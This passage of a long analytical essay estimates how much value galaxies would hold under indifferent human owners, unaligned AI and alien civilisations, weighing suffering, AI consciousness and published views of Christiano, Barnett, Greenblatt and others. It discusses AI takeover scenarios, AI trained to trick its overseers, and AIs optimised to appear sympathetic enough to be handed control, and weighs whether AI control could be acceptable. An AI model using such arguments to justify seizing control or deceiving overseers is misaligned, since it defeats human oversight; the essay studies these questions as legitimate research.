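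The optimistic case seems stronger for tasks that owners understand and can redesign, and the pessimistic case for minds that nobody suspects of having feelings. Baumann and Tomasik warn that suffering may come mainly from sources no one has thought of yet. That warning is reasonable, but there may also be unforeseen sources of happiness, so the unknown sources make *v* more uncertain without clearly lowering it.

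### How much suffering turns *v* negative

Suppose that 1 per cent of an owner's resources hold suffering and the other 99 per cent are worth 0.001 per unit. Let *d* be how bad the suffering is per unit of resources, on the scale where the best use is worth 1. Then

*v* = 0.99 × 0.001 − 0.01 × *d*,

which is zero when *d* is 0.099. For *v* to be negative, the suffering has to be about a tenth as bad per unit as the best use is good, or about a hundred times as concentrated as the value in the rest of the galaxy. If suffering counts ten times as much, the threshold falls to 0.0099, which is about ten times as concentrated.

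The table gives the same threshold for other shares of resources. In each row, resources without suffering are worth 0.001 per unit.

| Share of resources holding suffering | Threshold for *d*, equal weight | Threshold for *d*, suffering weighted ten times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 0.099 | 0.0099 |
| 10% | 0.009 | 0.0009 |
| 50% | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

Owners in this example reach only 0.001 because they aren't trying to create as much value as possible. They aren't trying to create suffering either, so its density might be just as low. With *d* at 0.001, the galaxy in the main example is worth 0.00098, or 0.00089 with the tenfold weight, so the suffering hardly affects its value. Suffering would have to fill half of the resources to bring *v* to zero, or one-eleventh of them with the tenfold weight.

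But suffering could be much more concentrated than value if most of the owner's resources hold no minds. A planet-sized shrine, for example, has no value in itself, but the computers that run its builders contain a great deal of experience. The estimate of *v* based on American households was about 0.003, nearly all of it from the 3 per cent of resources that owners gave away. Suppose these owners also ran workers who were as badly off as the recipients of the gifts were well off, with *d* at 0.1. Then *v* would be negative if the workers used more than 3 per cent of the resources, or more than 0.3 per cent with the tenfold weight.

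It takes much more suffering to bring *v* down to zero for owners near the top of the range. If 99 per cent of a galaxy is worth 0.05 per unit, suffering in the remaining 1 per cent has to be about five times as bad as the best use is good. So allowing for suffering mainly extends the lower end of the range. An evaluator who gives equal weight to happiness and suffering might extend it to about −0.005, the value of *v* if miserable workers use 8 per cent of the charitable household's resources.

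### Does pain cost as much energy as pleasure?

These thresholds leave open how large *d* could be. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, considered the extreme case of matter that produces as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, which he called *hedonium*, or as much pain as possible, which he called *dolorium*. If pleasure and suffering are all that matter, even small amounts of these could outweigh everything else in a galaxy.

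Let *H* be the units of pleasure that hedonium yields per joule, and *D* the units of pain that dolorium yields per joule. Shulman expects *H* and *D* to be equal unless we find a reason to think otherwise. If a feeling has to be open to reflection, or connected to memory and decisions, then those requirements apply to both pain and pleasure, and meeting them takes about the same energy for each.

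Shulman thinks evolution explains why pain can seem stronger than pleasure in human experience. The pain of a deadly injury may exceed the pleasure of sex because an animal loses far more offspring by dying than it gains from a single mating. But engineers who want to produce pleasure don't have to tie its strength to reproductive success, so they can make it as strong as their hardware allows.

If *H* equals *D*, a little benevolence could offset a lot of suffering. If 1 per cent of a galaxy contains suffering with *d* at 0.001, *v* falls by 0.00001. The owner could offset that by turning one part in 100,000 of the galaxy into hedonium, or one part in 10,000 if suffering counts ten times as much. Shulman notes that the owner need not be kind, because some agents might turn themselves or their copies into hedonium for selfish reasons.

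A commenter on Shulman's post argued that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so painful states may also be easier to reach. Stimulating a nerve in the skin can cause horrific pain, while nothing so simple produces great pleasure. Shulman answered that animals are wired this way because damage is easy to detect where it occurs, and artificial minds need not share this wiring. Another commenter accepted that pleasure and pain are symmetric but expected competition to favour agents who reproduce over agents who make matter optimised for pleasure or pain, so ordinary uses might still determine whether the overall outcome is good or bad.

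Knutsson (2017) objects that Shulman never explains what a unit of pleasure or pain is. He compares this to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient without saying what counts as one unit of each. One proposal is to count just-noticeable differences in feeling, but hardware optimised to produce these might produce an enormous number without any suffering that we would find especially severe. Shulman mentions people's choices and the number of neurons as evidence for the symmetry, and Knutsson replies that Shulman doesn't show how either supports it. Knutsson also points out that hardware for pain could be easier to build than hardware for pleasure, even if both used the same energy to run.

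The lack of a unit of feeling is a serious problem for Shulman's claim, and equally for the claim that pain takes fewer resources to produce than pleasure. The scale built from gambles needs no such unit. An evaluator can ask what chance of a galaxy of hedonium, with a galaxy of dolorium otherwise, would be exactly as good as an empty galaxy. If the answer is an even chance, dolorium scores −1, and if it is ten chances in eleven, dolorium scores −10. However, the answer combines the engineering question with a moral judgement about how bad suffering is.

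Shulman's argument also loses much of its force if pleasure is only one part of what makes a life good. The philosopher Thomas Hurka compares a world of intense mindless pleasure, which may be better than nothing but isn't very good, with a world of intense pain, which is terrible. If the best use of resources needs knowledge, friendship and freedom as well as pleasure, producing a unit of value may take far more energy than producing a unit of disvalue through pain. Suppose it takes a thousand times as much. A galaxy of dolorium is then worth −1,000 on the scale where the best use is 1, and suffering that a hedonist would put at 0.0001 has a *d* of 0.1. That is enough to make *v* negative in the 1 per cent example, and a small amount of hedonium would no longer compensate for it.

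### Giving suffering more weight

Weighting suffering ten times as heavily as happiness is a moderate version of a *suffering-focused* view, which holds that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness or other goods. A fixed weight can make a future with more happiness than suffering bad overall only if the two are fairly close in quantity. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, an event creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future with 10³⁵ happy ones. This counts as an s-risk because the suffering is vast in absolute terms. But if each unhappy life is as bad as each happy one is good, suffering would need more than ten billion times the weight of happiness to make that future worse than an empty one.

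Some views do this by denying that happiness can ever make up for torture. On such a view, any galaxy that contains torture-level suffering is worse than an empty one, so *v* is negative for almost every owner who runs many minds. Separate aggregation gets close to the same result when the ceiling on goods is low. However, the view that nothing makes up for torture does not fit the gamble-based scale. It violates continuity, because no chance of the best future, however high, would compensate for the remaining chance of torture.

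Other views allow no positive scores. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* describes Epicurean views on which the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure. If that is right, no experience is better than contentment, and a galaxy of perfectly contented people is no better than an empty one. An evaluator with this view cannot score the best use at 1 and an unused galaxy at 0, since they are equally good, and can measure only harms.

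The main argument for these stronger views starts from the *very repugnant conclusion*, which the total view implies. According to the total view, a world with a huge number of people in constant torment would be better than one where a large population has wonderful lives and no suffering, as long as the first world also had enough people with lives barely worth living. A view on which happiness cannot outweigh torture avoids this conclusion, but giving suffering a fixed extra weight does not, because ten times as many barely good lives would make up for a tenfold weight.

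That view is also hard to accept, because it implies that a universe of flourishing people would be worse than a lifeless one if a single person suffered enough. And since pains vary in small steps from a pinprick to torture, the view implies that at some point a slightly worse pain becomes one that no amount of happiness can outweigh.

Each side also offers an explanation for why the other's intuitions might be mistaken. Shulman suspects that people underrate extreme pleasure because they have so little experience of it, and that someone who had felt both extremes would give suffering less extra weight. Defenders of suffering-focused views reply that evolution would lead creatures to think their lives were worth living whether or not they were. Neither explanation shows which weight is correct, and a weight of ten is well within the range of views that thoughtful people hold.

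### Published verdicts on the future as a whole

Several writers have tried to judge whether a future in which humanity spreads into space would be good or bad overall. Their answers need some adjustment before they apply here, because they cover everyone's resources and don't all compare the future with empty space.

Tomasik thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that space colonisation by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it prevents. His main reason is that life on a planet captures only a tiny fraction of its star's light, so a civilisation that harnessed the rest could run vastly more minds than nature does. Even if every reachable planet held suffering animals and people were committed to helping them, he expects the new minds would add more suffering than the rescues removed, unless suffering were extremely rare among the new minds.

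His figure counts only suffering. In a future with 10²⁵ unhappy beings and 10³⁵ happy ones, colonisation would have increased suffering, but *v* could still be strongly positive. The 70 per cent is therefore the probability that *v* is negative only for someone who gives no weight to happiness or other goods.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, ask whether preventing human extinction would make the long-term future better. According to a critic's summary, they first argue that our descendants will tend to have values we would endorse on reflection and the technology to act on them. For readers who care most about suffering, they add that others might colonise space if humanity didn't, and do it worse, and that our descendants might relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere.

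The last two considerations concern what would happen without humanity, so they don't raise *v*, which compares a use of resources with leaving them unused. The claim about motives is the one that matters for *v*. Brauner and Grosse-Holz make a rough estimate of whether humanity would relieve more suffering in space than it caused. They assume that future agents will spend 40 times as many resources on altruistic aims as on anti-altruistic ones. The critic accepts the other steps but thinks the ratio should be at most 10 to 1, and calculates that this reverses their conclusion. A change of that size is well within the uncertainty about what people's descendants will want.

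The ratio also leaves out most incidental suffering. An owner who runs miserable workers to build a palace devotes no resources to anti-altruistic aims, and neither does an idealist who fills planets with wildlife. A civilisation could have a ratio of a thousand to one and still cause a great deal of suffering through its ordinary activities. The critic makes a related point about people who want to spread life because they think life is good. Much of the suffering would then come from projects that Brauner and Grosse-Holz might count as altruistic.

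| Assessment | Verdict | Premise that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman | Good, given slightly more hedonium than dolorium | Pain and pleasure cost the same energy, and only they matter |
| Brauner and Grosse-Holz | Survival is better than extinction in expectation | Future agents will mostly pursue aims we would endorse |
| The critic's reply | Survival is not reliably better | Suffering weighs more, and much of it is a by-product |
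| Tomasik | About 70% likely to increase suffering | More computing means more minds, some of which suffer |

The first two assessments rely mainly on what people will want to create, and the last two on what they will create as by-products. By-products deserve more attention here than in a forecast of the whole future, because ordinary owners by definition aren't trying to bring about the best outcome. But if an owner wanted happy societies and gave them a tenth of a galaxy, the happiness would probably far outweigh the incidental suffering, unless suffering counts for much more than happiness. The risk of a negative *v* is greatest with owners who use vast numbers of minds for purposes unrelated to anyone's welfare.

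## The value of resources controlled by unaligned AI

An unaligned AI that took control of most galaxies could fill them with suffering workers, which could make *v* negative. It could also run no minds that feel anything, which would put *v* near zero. Or it might have absorbed enough human values in training to build something good. The disagreement about which to expect is easier to follow when split into four questions:

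- Do the AI, and the minds it creates, feel anything?
- If they do, do their lives go well?
- How much of its resources does the AI use to create things that are good in themselves, and how good are they?
- Does it care at all about what humans or other agents want?

Let *a* be the share of resources that the AI devotes to good ends, and *e* the value-efficiency it achieves with that share. Of the rest, let *w* be the fraction that runs working minds, *c* the probability that those minds are conscious, and *q* their value-efficiency if they are. The expected value is then

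*v* = *a* × *e* + (1 − *a*) × *c* × *w* × *q*.

For the monument builders described earlier, *w* was 2 per cent and *q* was 0.05, so the second term cannot exceed 0.001, even if the builders are certainly conscious. The first term could in principle reach 1, so the AI's aims could matter much more than its workers' feelings. The AI's concern for others is counted in *a*, because an AI that cares about what humans want may set something aside for them.

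### Christiano on sympathy for AI descendants

In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked which unaligned AIs people should be happy to see inherit the universe. Many people told him they would welcome AI descendants whatever those descendants chose to do. They agreed that an AI devoted to making paperclips would be a disaster, but they didn't expect anyone to build one with such dull goals.

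Christiano suspects that these people think of AI systems as children, and he finds it just as accurate to think of the systems as corporations. He imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading from star to star, pursuing a strange machine equivalent of profit. He doesn't claim that this is a good forecast, and he allows that what such a company does might turn out to be valuable. He argues that neither comparison can settle the question, which is a hard one about both AI and morality.

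He also distinguishes whether an AI deserves moral consideration from whether it has good values. An AI might deserve kind treatment because it is conscious, and still make terrible use of a galaxy. Bradley and Saad argue that developers could create a threat to humanity or mistreat a being that merits moral consideration, and that avoiding both dangers would be extremely hard. Someone who accepts this argument can still oppose giving such a being control of anything.

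Christiano worries that people will confuse the two, because companies will soon be able to optimise AI systems to seem sympathetic. An AI with PepsiCo's goals could then be better than any human at appearing human, and anyone who doubted its fitness to rule would look like a moral monster. He also sees a real risk of the opposite mistake, since people have often been terrible to creatures that deserved better.

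### When Christiano would hand over control

Christiano calls an AI a *good successor* if giving it the universe is better than a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. On the scale built from gambles, if extinction scores 0 and an aligned AI would lead to a future worth 0.1, the gamble is worth 0.09, so a good successor has to achieve more than 0.09. That threshold is 90 per cent of what people would achieve with an aligned AI, and they may achieve far less than the best feasible future.

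He thinks some unaligned AIs would pass, and his main example is a civilisation of simulated aliens. People would simulate a planet like Earth, wait for evolution to produce a civilisation slightly less mature than ours, then show its members the real world and let them take over. Because the aliens would run on computers, they would think much faster than we do and have little to fear from ecological collapse. They would also find it easier to align their own AI, because it would not think much faster than they do.

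Christiano's reason for trusting the simulated aliens is a version of the golden rule. If we would want aliens in our position to do this for us, we have some reason to do it for them. If every civilisation did it, each would give up its own world and gain another, which seems better than each accepting a 10 per cent risk of extinction. But selfish civilisations would keep their own worlds and take others' too. Christiano would therefore test the simulated aliens first and release them only if they would have made the same offer. If one civilisation in ten passed the test, finding one would take about ten times as much simulation.

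Commenters doubted that anyone could run the test. To predict whether the aliens would pass control on, we would have to predict how they would judge aliens of their own, which requires understanding an unfamiliar society well. One commenter thought this might be as hard as alignment. Christiano calls the scheme implausible and rather crazy, and doesn't propose it as a practical way to build AI.

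The example separates two ways a successor can be good. It can use our galaxies well, or its release can be part of a pattern in which distant civilisations treat one another well. Christiano leans slightly towards thinking the second matters more, but only the first counts towards *v*, so his argument could justify handing over a galaxy even if the new owners then use it badly.

### Is a good successor just an aligned one?

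One commenter objected that any AI worth handing the universe to would in effect be aligned. If we prefer the simulated aliens to a 10 per cent risk of extinction, we must be hoping they share much of what we care about. A strange civilisation can be wonderful, but few people would want a boring one, and that preference is a human value.

Another commenter pointed out that Christiano uses *aligned* narrowly, to mean that an AI is trying to do what someone wants. In this sense, an assistant who buys apples because he thinks his employer likes them is aligned with her even if she prefers oranges. The simulated aliens are not trying to do what we want, so they are unaligned, however good their civilisation may be. The first commenter accepted this but replied that an AI's moral worth depends on what it actually does.

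Both are right, and together they show that *v* depends on how far the AI's goals overlap with the correct values, whatever its makers intended. The overlap can be partial. A civilisation that cares about joy and discovery but not music might achieve a good deal of value, while one that shares only our love of symmetry might achieve almost none.

A third commenter argued that even a universe of paperclips would not be so bad, since humanity would at least have left a permanent mark. Christiano replied that this makes it a question of degree. He thinks that even if a universe of paperclips is halfway between extinction and flourishing, avoiding it is nearly as important as avoiding extinction.

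### Barnett's case that alignment may be neutral

In 2024 Matthew Barnett argued that, for a total utilitarian, it is unclear whether unaligned AIs would do worse than humans. Total utilitarians don't mind whose welfare it is, so if AIs have welfare too, making them share human preferences is useful only if those preferences lead to more total welfare.

Barnett considers two reasons why unaligned AIs might create less value with the resources they control. One is that they are less likely to be conscious. He replies that octopuses seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor with humans was a flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved at least twice in such different brains, it may arise in most sophisticated minds. He adds that the leading theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, which computers can do too.

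The other reason is that humans are more likely than unaligned AIs to want to create happy beings. Barnett doubts this because so few humans are total utilitarians. Most people want to preserve wild habitats, even though computers on that land could support vast numbers of minds. He thinks the most common reason for creating more conscious beings is to use them for something else, as farmers do with livestock. AIs that learned from human writing would pick up human moral concepts, but might not pick up the intuitions that make people resist utilitarian conclusions.

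He concludes that alignment may be roughly neutral on this view. He estimated a probability of more than 30 per cent, and perhaps more than 40, that alignment work is harmful by total utilitarian standards. He supports it anyway because he also cares about people alive today, who would benefit from AIs that share their preferences.

**Consciousness.** Octopuses are good evidence that evolution can produce consciousness more than once, but evolution worked under constraints that engineers don't face. One critic noted that an animal learns and acts with the same brain, and that pain and pleasure may exist to make this possible. When developers train a neural network, a separate program adjusts it after each attempt, and the network never receives the reward as an input. The critic gave a 20 per cent chance that something like this explanation of animal feelings is right, but called the number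 made up. Barnett's premise is therefore plausible but far from certain.

Few humans are utilitarians, but if value is linear in resources, a small minority can produce most of it. Suppose 1 per cent of human-owned resources go to near-best uses, and the other 99 per cent achieve 0.003 of the best possible value per unit. The minority then contributes about 0.01 of the maximum total value, and everyone else about 0.003. Whether AIs would do as well as humans depends on whether a similar minority of them, or a similar part of their goals, would favour near-best uses. The rarity of human utilitarians is little evidence of whether this would happen.

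The same critic offered a simple model. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values, and human civilisation contains a thousand of them, including yours, each with equal influence. Your values then guide a thousandth of human resources. If an AI's values are drawn at random from the million, your values would on average guide only a millionth of its resources, however many different values it ends up with.

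Barnett answered that wanting to create good experiences is a simple idea that many kinds of conscious mind might arrive at, not one option among a million. The critic replied that people become utilitarians partly because they feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, and an AI might lack these. Barnett countered that explicit utilitarianism seems more common among autistic people, whom he describes as having less of the empathy that involves sharing others' emotions. He admits that this evidence is anecdotal. It also concerns people who still feel pleasure and pain.

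**AIs learn from human data.** Training on human writing makes it likely that an AI will understand human values, but it could understand them without sharing them. Barnett accepts this and claims only that the resulting goals are unlikely to be as perverse as maximising paperclips. He compares an unaligned AI to a docile employee who fits into the surrounding culture but doesn't share all of the employer's goals. An AI like that would probably use galaxies better than a paperclip maximiser would, but it also seems less likely to seize them.

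### Greenblatt on aims and by-products

Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that Barnett had missed the considerations that matter most to a utilitarian who cares about scale. Barnett had written that economic efficiency would mainly determine how conscious AIs are created in a human-controlled future, and that efficiency would work in much the same way whoever was in charge. Greenblatt expects almost all of the value to come from people who deliberately create it, because a mind designed to have a wonderful life can hold far more value per unit of computation than one designed to do a job.

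Suppose the economy uses a tenth of all computation and its workers have a value-efficiency of 0.001, so they contribute 0.0001. If people set aside 1 per cent of computation for near-best lives, those lives contribute 0.01, a hundred times as much. A human-controlled future and an AI-controlled one could therefore differ greatly in value even if their workers contributed the same amount.

Barnett answered that most deliberate consumption aims at happiness too, and that an intensely good experience counts for as much when an AI gives it to itself for selfish reasons as when a philanthropist creates it. Greenblatt agreed that motives don't matter but expected selfish agents to create far fewer minds. Selfish AIs, like human owners, would create much more value only if their selfish wants never ran out. Greenblatt also thinks current training is more likely to produce AIs that care about causing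 certain outcomes than about their own experiences.

Greenblatt also expects that over millions of years many humans will reflect on their values, grow much more intelligent and come to agree more. He thinks people who don't reflect will probably compete for status through things like land on Earth or the most beautiful stars. If they hold 90 per cent of the wealth but don't care about computation, the people with the other 10 per cent could buy most of it cheaply.

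This is the weakest part of Greenblatt's reply, because he offers little evidence that reflection leads people to agree. Barnett objected that there are many ways to reflect, and most of them may not lead to the same conclusions. He also asked why someone who trusts future humans to reflect well should not trust AIs to do the same. Greenblatt answers that he shares more with other humans to begin with, so their reflection is more likely to reach conclusions he would endorse.

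### How alien the values might be

On the most pessimistic view, an unaligned AI's goals are close to random. Yudkowsky's argument that value is fragile then implies that *v* is near zero, because almost every goal lacks something essential. One commenter on Christiano's essay drew this conclusion and thought a good successor would have to come from a process that approximately copies human values, such as rerunning evolution.

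Training on human data is a process of this kind, though a very rough one. Greenblatt describes a future AI that has spent the equivalent of 100 million years predicting low-quality web text, after which its developers reward it for results, even when it gets them by tricking its overseers. He considers this somewhat worse than the typical case. For comparison, at one second per token (a word or piece of a word), reading the 100 trillion tokens in a very large training run of that time would take about 3 million years. Such an AI would know humans extremely well, but it might mainly have learned to get good scores from them.

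Whether an AI has taken over is also evidence about its values. *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* argues that AI systems will probably be nicer than people on average, but that a successful takeover suggests developers' alignment techniques failed completely. The takeover mostly shows that developers failed to make the AI honest and willing to accept correction, but it also makes it more likely that the AI's values are alien and worthless. A human who seized power would probably also be worse than the average human, and more likely than an AI to be vengeful or sadistic.

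The size of this effect depends on how much more likely an AI with alien values is to take over than one with decent values. Suppose that before any takeover, decent and alien values are equally likely.

| Chance of takeover if values are decent | Chance of takeover if values are alien | Overall chance of takeover | Chance that values are decent, given takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 25% | 40% |
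| 5% | 45% | 25% | 10% |

Greenblatt puts the overall chance of takeover at about 25 per cent and treats a takeover as strong evidence that developers failed, as in the second row. Barnett doubts that the evidence is strong, partly because people use "takeover" for everything from a violent coup to a gradual shift of influence. A gradual shift would be closer to the first row. An evaluator therefore needs to decide how the AI gained control of the galaxies before estimating what it will do with them.

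In his 2024 essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks how far a preference for human values is justified. Robin Hanson had suggested that fear of AI is largely partiality towards our own kind. Carlsmith answers that people can object to what an AI would do, such as killing everyone, without caring what it is made of. But he also thinks the fragility argument applies more widely than its defenders want. If a small difference in values becomes enormous once an agent optimises hard enough, then other humans, whose values also differ slightly from ours, might create futures we would find nearly worthless.

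Someone who accepts strong fragility should therefore lower their estimates for both AIs and other humans, and the gap between them may be smaller than it first seemed. Carlsmith argues that decency, tolerance and respect for other agents' boundaries are part of what is best in human values and apply to AIs with goals unlike ours, but he doesn't conclude that any values are good enough. His argument supports treating such AIs fairly and perhaps sharing some resources with them, but treating them fairly doesn't make what they do with their share more valuable. He returned to the question of how human-like AI needs to be in a December 2025 talk, speaking only for himself although he then worked at Anthropic.

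### What studies of AI preferences have found

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They repeatedly made each model choose between two described outcomes, then fitted a statistical model that gives every outcome a utility with some random variation. Larger language models made choices that fitted the statistical model better and contained fewer cycles in which a model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

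Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued lives in some countries several times as much as lives in others, and its own wellbeing more than that of a middle-class American. None of the models' developers had intended these preferences. If the choices reflect what the models would pursue, training on human data can produce values that are wrong even though they are coherent and partly familiar.

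*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives a reason for caution about inferring a model's values from its answers. Leading models' answers to survey-style questions about values changed substantially with the format of the question, and their answers on one topic didn't predict their answers on others. Forcing a choice makes the problem worse, because a model that regards two outcomes as equal still has to pick one, and any small bias in how it picks will look like a preference.

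Anthropic (2025) reports in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that when researchers let two copies of the model talk with no task, the conversations usually drifted towards gratitude, consciousness and spiritual themes. These conversations don't show how the model would use cosmic resources, but they don't look like the pursuit of a random goal either.

All three studies measure what models say or do in short conversations, where the models had nothing at stake and no power to act on their answers. Choosing between two written outcomes is very different from deciding how to use a galaxy. An AI capable of taking over would also have gone through much more training than these models, and might know when researchers were testing it. The studies are some evidence against the idea that AI values are random noise, but they barely constrain *a* and *e*.

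### Evidence on AI consciousness

In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) listed the properties a conscious system would have according to each of the main scientific theories of consciousness. They judged that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with most of these properties.

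In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model while it was running and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. The best model detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. This shows that a model's reports about itself sometimes depend on its internal states and are not just copied from human writing. However, a thermostat with a fault light also reports its own state, so such access doesn't show that the model feels anything.

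Gurnee and colleagues' July 2026 work on workspace-like representations is relevant to *global workspace theory*, which holds that a mental content becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. How much evidence of a workspace in an AI matters depends on how much you trust the theory. Suppose you give the theory a 30 per cent chance of being true, the AI a 30 per cent chance of having a workspace, and the AI a 20 per cent chance of being conscious if the theory is false. Proof that the AI has a workspace would then raise your probability that it is conscious from 23 to 44 per cent.

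Even if we were certain that the minds involved were conscious, we wouldn't know the sign of *q*, because their experiences could be pleasant, painful or neither. One reader of Barnett's essay thought that intelligent AIs would have little use for pain, since they could foresee damage without it, but that fear and stress might still help them work. The same worry applies to digital workers under human owners, and control by an AI doesn't obviously make the problem better or worse.

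### A small amount of concern for others

Even an AI misaligned enough to take over might care slightly about people. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives this as one reason such an AI might keep humans alive, along with the possibility that other powerful agents would compensate it for doing so. If the AI gave humans a billionth of the reachable universe, they would have 20 galaxies, enough for a vast number of happy lives.

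How much a trace of kindness matters depends on the shape of the value function. On a linear view, those 20 galaxies could add at most 10⁻⁹ to *v*. On a bounded view with joint aggregation and a low ceiling, they could be enough for a nearly perfect future, provided the rest of the AI's galaxies were not bad on balance.

But an AI that cares slightly about people might not give them even a small share of its resources. Someone may care a little about an old building and still demolish it if they want the land more. In a discussion of this point, one participant distinguished an agent that would spend a billionth of its resources on something however rich it became from one whose spending depends on what else it could buy. The second kind of agent might spend a smaller fraction as it grew richer. So even an AI that cares a little about people might give them fewer than twenty galaxies.

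### Published guesses

Several of these writers have given rough estimates. Christiano guessed that unaligned AIs flourishing on their own terms would recover 25 per cent of the value humanity loses by failing to build an aligned one. He added that more thought could lower this to 0 or raise it above 90 per cent. In a 2021 interview with Filan, he described a future run by such an AI as probably better than a barren Earth but still very bad.

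| Guess | Value of unaligned AI control | Value of human control on the same scale |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 25% | 100%, with aligned AI |
| Barnett, by his own values | 15% | 100%, with aligned AI built tomorrow |
| Greenblatt, relative to humanity | 10–30% | 100% |
| Greenblatt, relative to his own control | about 11% | about 67% |
| Greenblatt, the same comparison at another time | 1–5% | 5–20% |

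Barnett's figure gives extra weight to people alive today, so it isn't an estimate of *v* on a linear view. Greenblatt's last two rows differ by up to a factor of eleven in what unaligned AI achieves, but in both, AI control is worth roughly a fifth of human control. His estimate of the ratio seems more stable than his estimate of either value. If a human-controlled future is worth 0.05 to 0.1, as MacAskill guesses, then 10 to 30 per cent of that gives a *v* between 0.005 and 0.03.

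That range lies inside the one for ordinary human owners, 0.003 to 0.05. This doesn't settle the matter in Barnett's favor, because Greenblatt expects most of the value of a human-controlled future to come from other people, who aim at the good.

Greenblatt also considers unaligned AI control much better than a universe whose resources nobody ever uses on a large scale. He considers it somewhat worse than a universe where no civilisation from Earth spreads into space, because aliens might then settle some of the same galaxies. He attributes perhaps half of the value of AI control to the AI's own use of resources and the rest to acausal trade, in which agents who can never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other will do. *v* measures the value of a use before any trade, so it should include only the AI's own use.

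A reader who gives some weight to suffering-focused views disagreed and thought the expected value of AI control was negative. Greenblatt replied that the worst use of computation might be about five times as bad as the best use is good, but that suffering produced as a by-product would be far less concentrated than either. He sees no convincing reason why an AI would want to produce extreme suffering for its own sake. The reader was more worried than Greenblatt about threats between civilisations, which are a separate danger.

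### Keeping the option open

Christiano thinks people should not hand control to an unaligned AI, even one that is probably a good successor, if they can build an aligned one instead, because they could then study whether the successor is good and hand over later. Suppose human control is worth 0.03, and AI control is equally likely to be worth 0 or 0.1. Handing over now has an expected value of 0.05. If people kept control, learned the truth and handed over only if AI control was worth 0.1, the expected value would be 0.065.

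Barnett objects that this option is valuable only if the people in charge would use it well. If they would hand over control in only a fifth of the cases where they should, keeping control is worth 0.037, less than handing over immediately. He argues that delay is also harmful because people alive today will die of old age while they wait for what advanced AI could do for them. His first point is a good reason not to count option value twice by adding it to a forecast that is already optimistic about human decisions.

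### Four combinations of assumptions

The final table combines the two most important questions, whether the AI's minds are conscious and whether it aims at welfare to any extent. An AI with no such aim uses none of its resources for good ends and 2 per cent of them to run workers. If the workers are conscious, their value-efficiency is 0.05 or −0.05. An unconscious AI that partly aims at welfare has learned about it only from human descriptions. It uses a tenth of its resources to create happy beings and achieves a tenth of the best value possible with those resources. A conscious AI that partly aims at welfare, including its own, uses half of its resources this way, with the same efficiency.

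The probabilities assume a 50 per cent chance of consciousness and an independent 30 per cent chance that the AI aims partly at welfare. The probability-weighted average of *v* is about 0.009 if the workers are happy, and about 0.005 if they are miserable and suffering counts ten times as much as happiness. Most of the value comes from the last row in both cases. Someone who thinks a takeover shows that the AI has alien values might put the chance of welfare aims at 5 per cent, which would lower the averages to 0.002 and −0.003.

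| Are the AI's minds conscious? | Does it aim partly at welfare? | Probability | *v* with happy workers | *v* with miserable workers, suffering weighted ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0.35 | 0.001 | −0.01 |
| No | Yes | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.045 |

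## The value of resources controlled by alien civilisations

Greenblatt thinks an unaligned AI from Earth would be somewhat worse than no expansion from Earth. To test this view, we need to estimate *r*, the fraction of the resources within humanity's reach that aliens would eventually take if humanity never did, and *a*, the value-efficiency that aliens would achieve with them. Astronomy provides some evidence about *r*, but there is almost no direct evidence about *a*.

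### A model of expanding civilisations

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) presents a three-parameter model of *grabby* civilisations. These spread at a constant speed, visibly change the regions they control, and keep them unless another grabby civilisation takes over. No independent civilisation like ours can arise inside their territory.

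- **How the chance of a new civilisation grows with time.** Suppose evolution must pass *n* "hard steps", each of which would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing them all by time *T* is then proportional to *T*^*n*. With *n* = 6, their middle estimate, doubling the time makes success 64 times as likely.
- **How often grabby civilisations are born.** They treat today's date as a typical birth date for one. They argue that this works even if humanity never expands, just as you can estimate a planet's gravity from how high you could jump without jumping.
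- **How fast they spread.** If they spread slowly, we would probably see their territories as huge patches in the sky. If they travel nearly as fast as light, they arrive soon after the first sight of them, so few places have a view of them and are still unoccupied. Since we see no patches, they infer a speed above half that of light.

Earth's history gives two estimates of *n*, the number of hard steps. On planets that produce advanced life before their habitable window closes, the hard steps and the habitable time left over all have the same average length. Earth's window is about 5.4 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain, which suggests about four steps. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, which suggests about twelve steps.

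The model is meant to explain why we are so early. Many small stars will outlast the Sun by a factor of hundreds or more, and the power law makes late arrivals much more likely. Over 99 per cent of advanced life should therefore appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. Grabby civilisations would set a deadline, because no independent civilisation could arise after they had filled the universe.

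Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one 200 million to 2 billion years from now. If 20 billion galaxies are within humanity's reach, it would hold at most about 0.15 per cent of them. Neighbours this close would take almost everything humanity didn't take, so *r* would be near 1.

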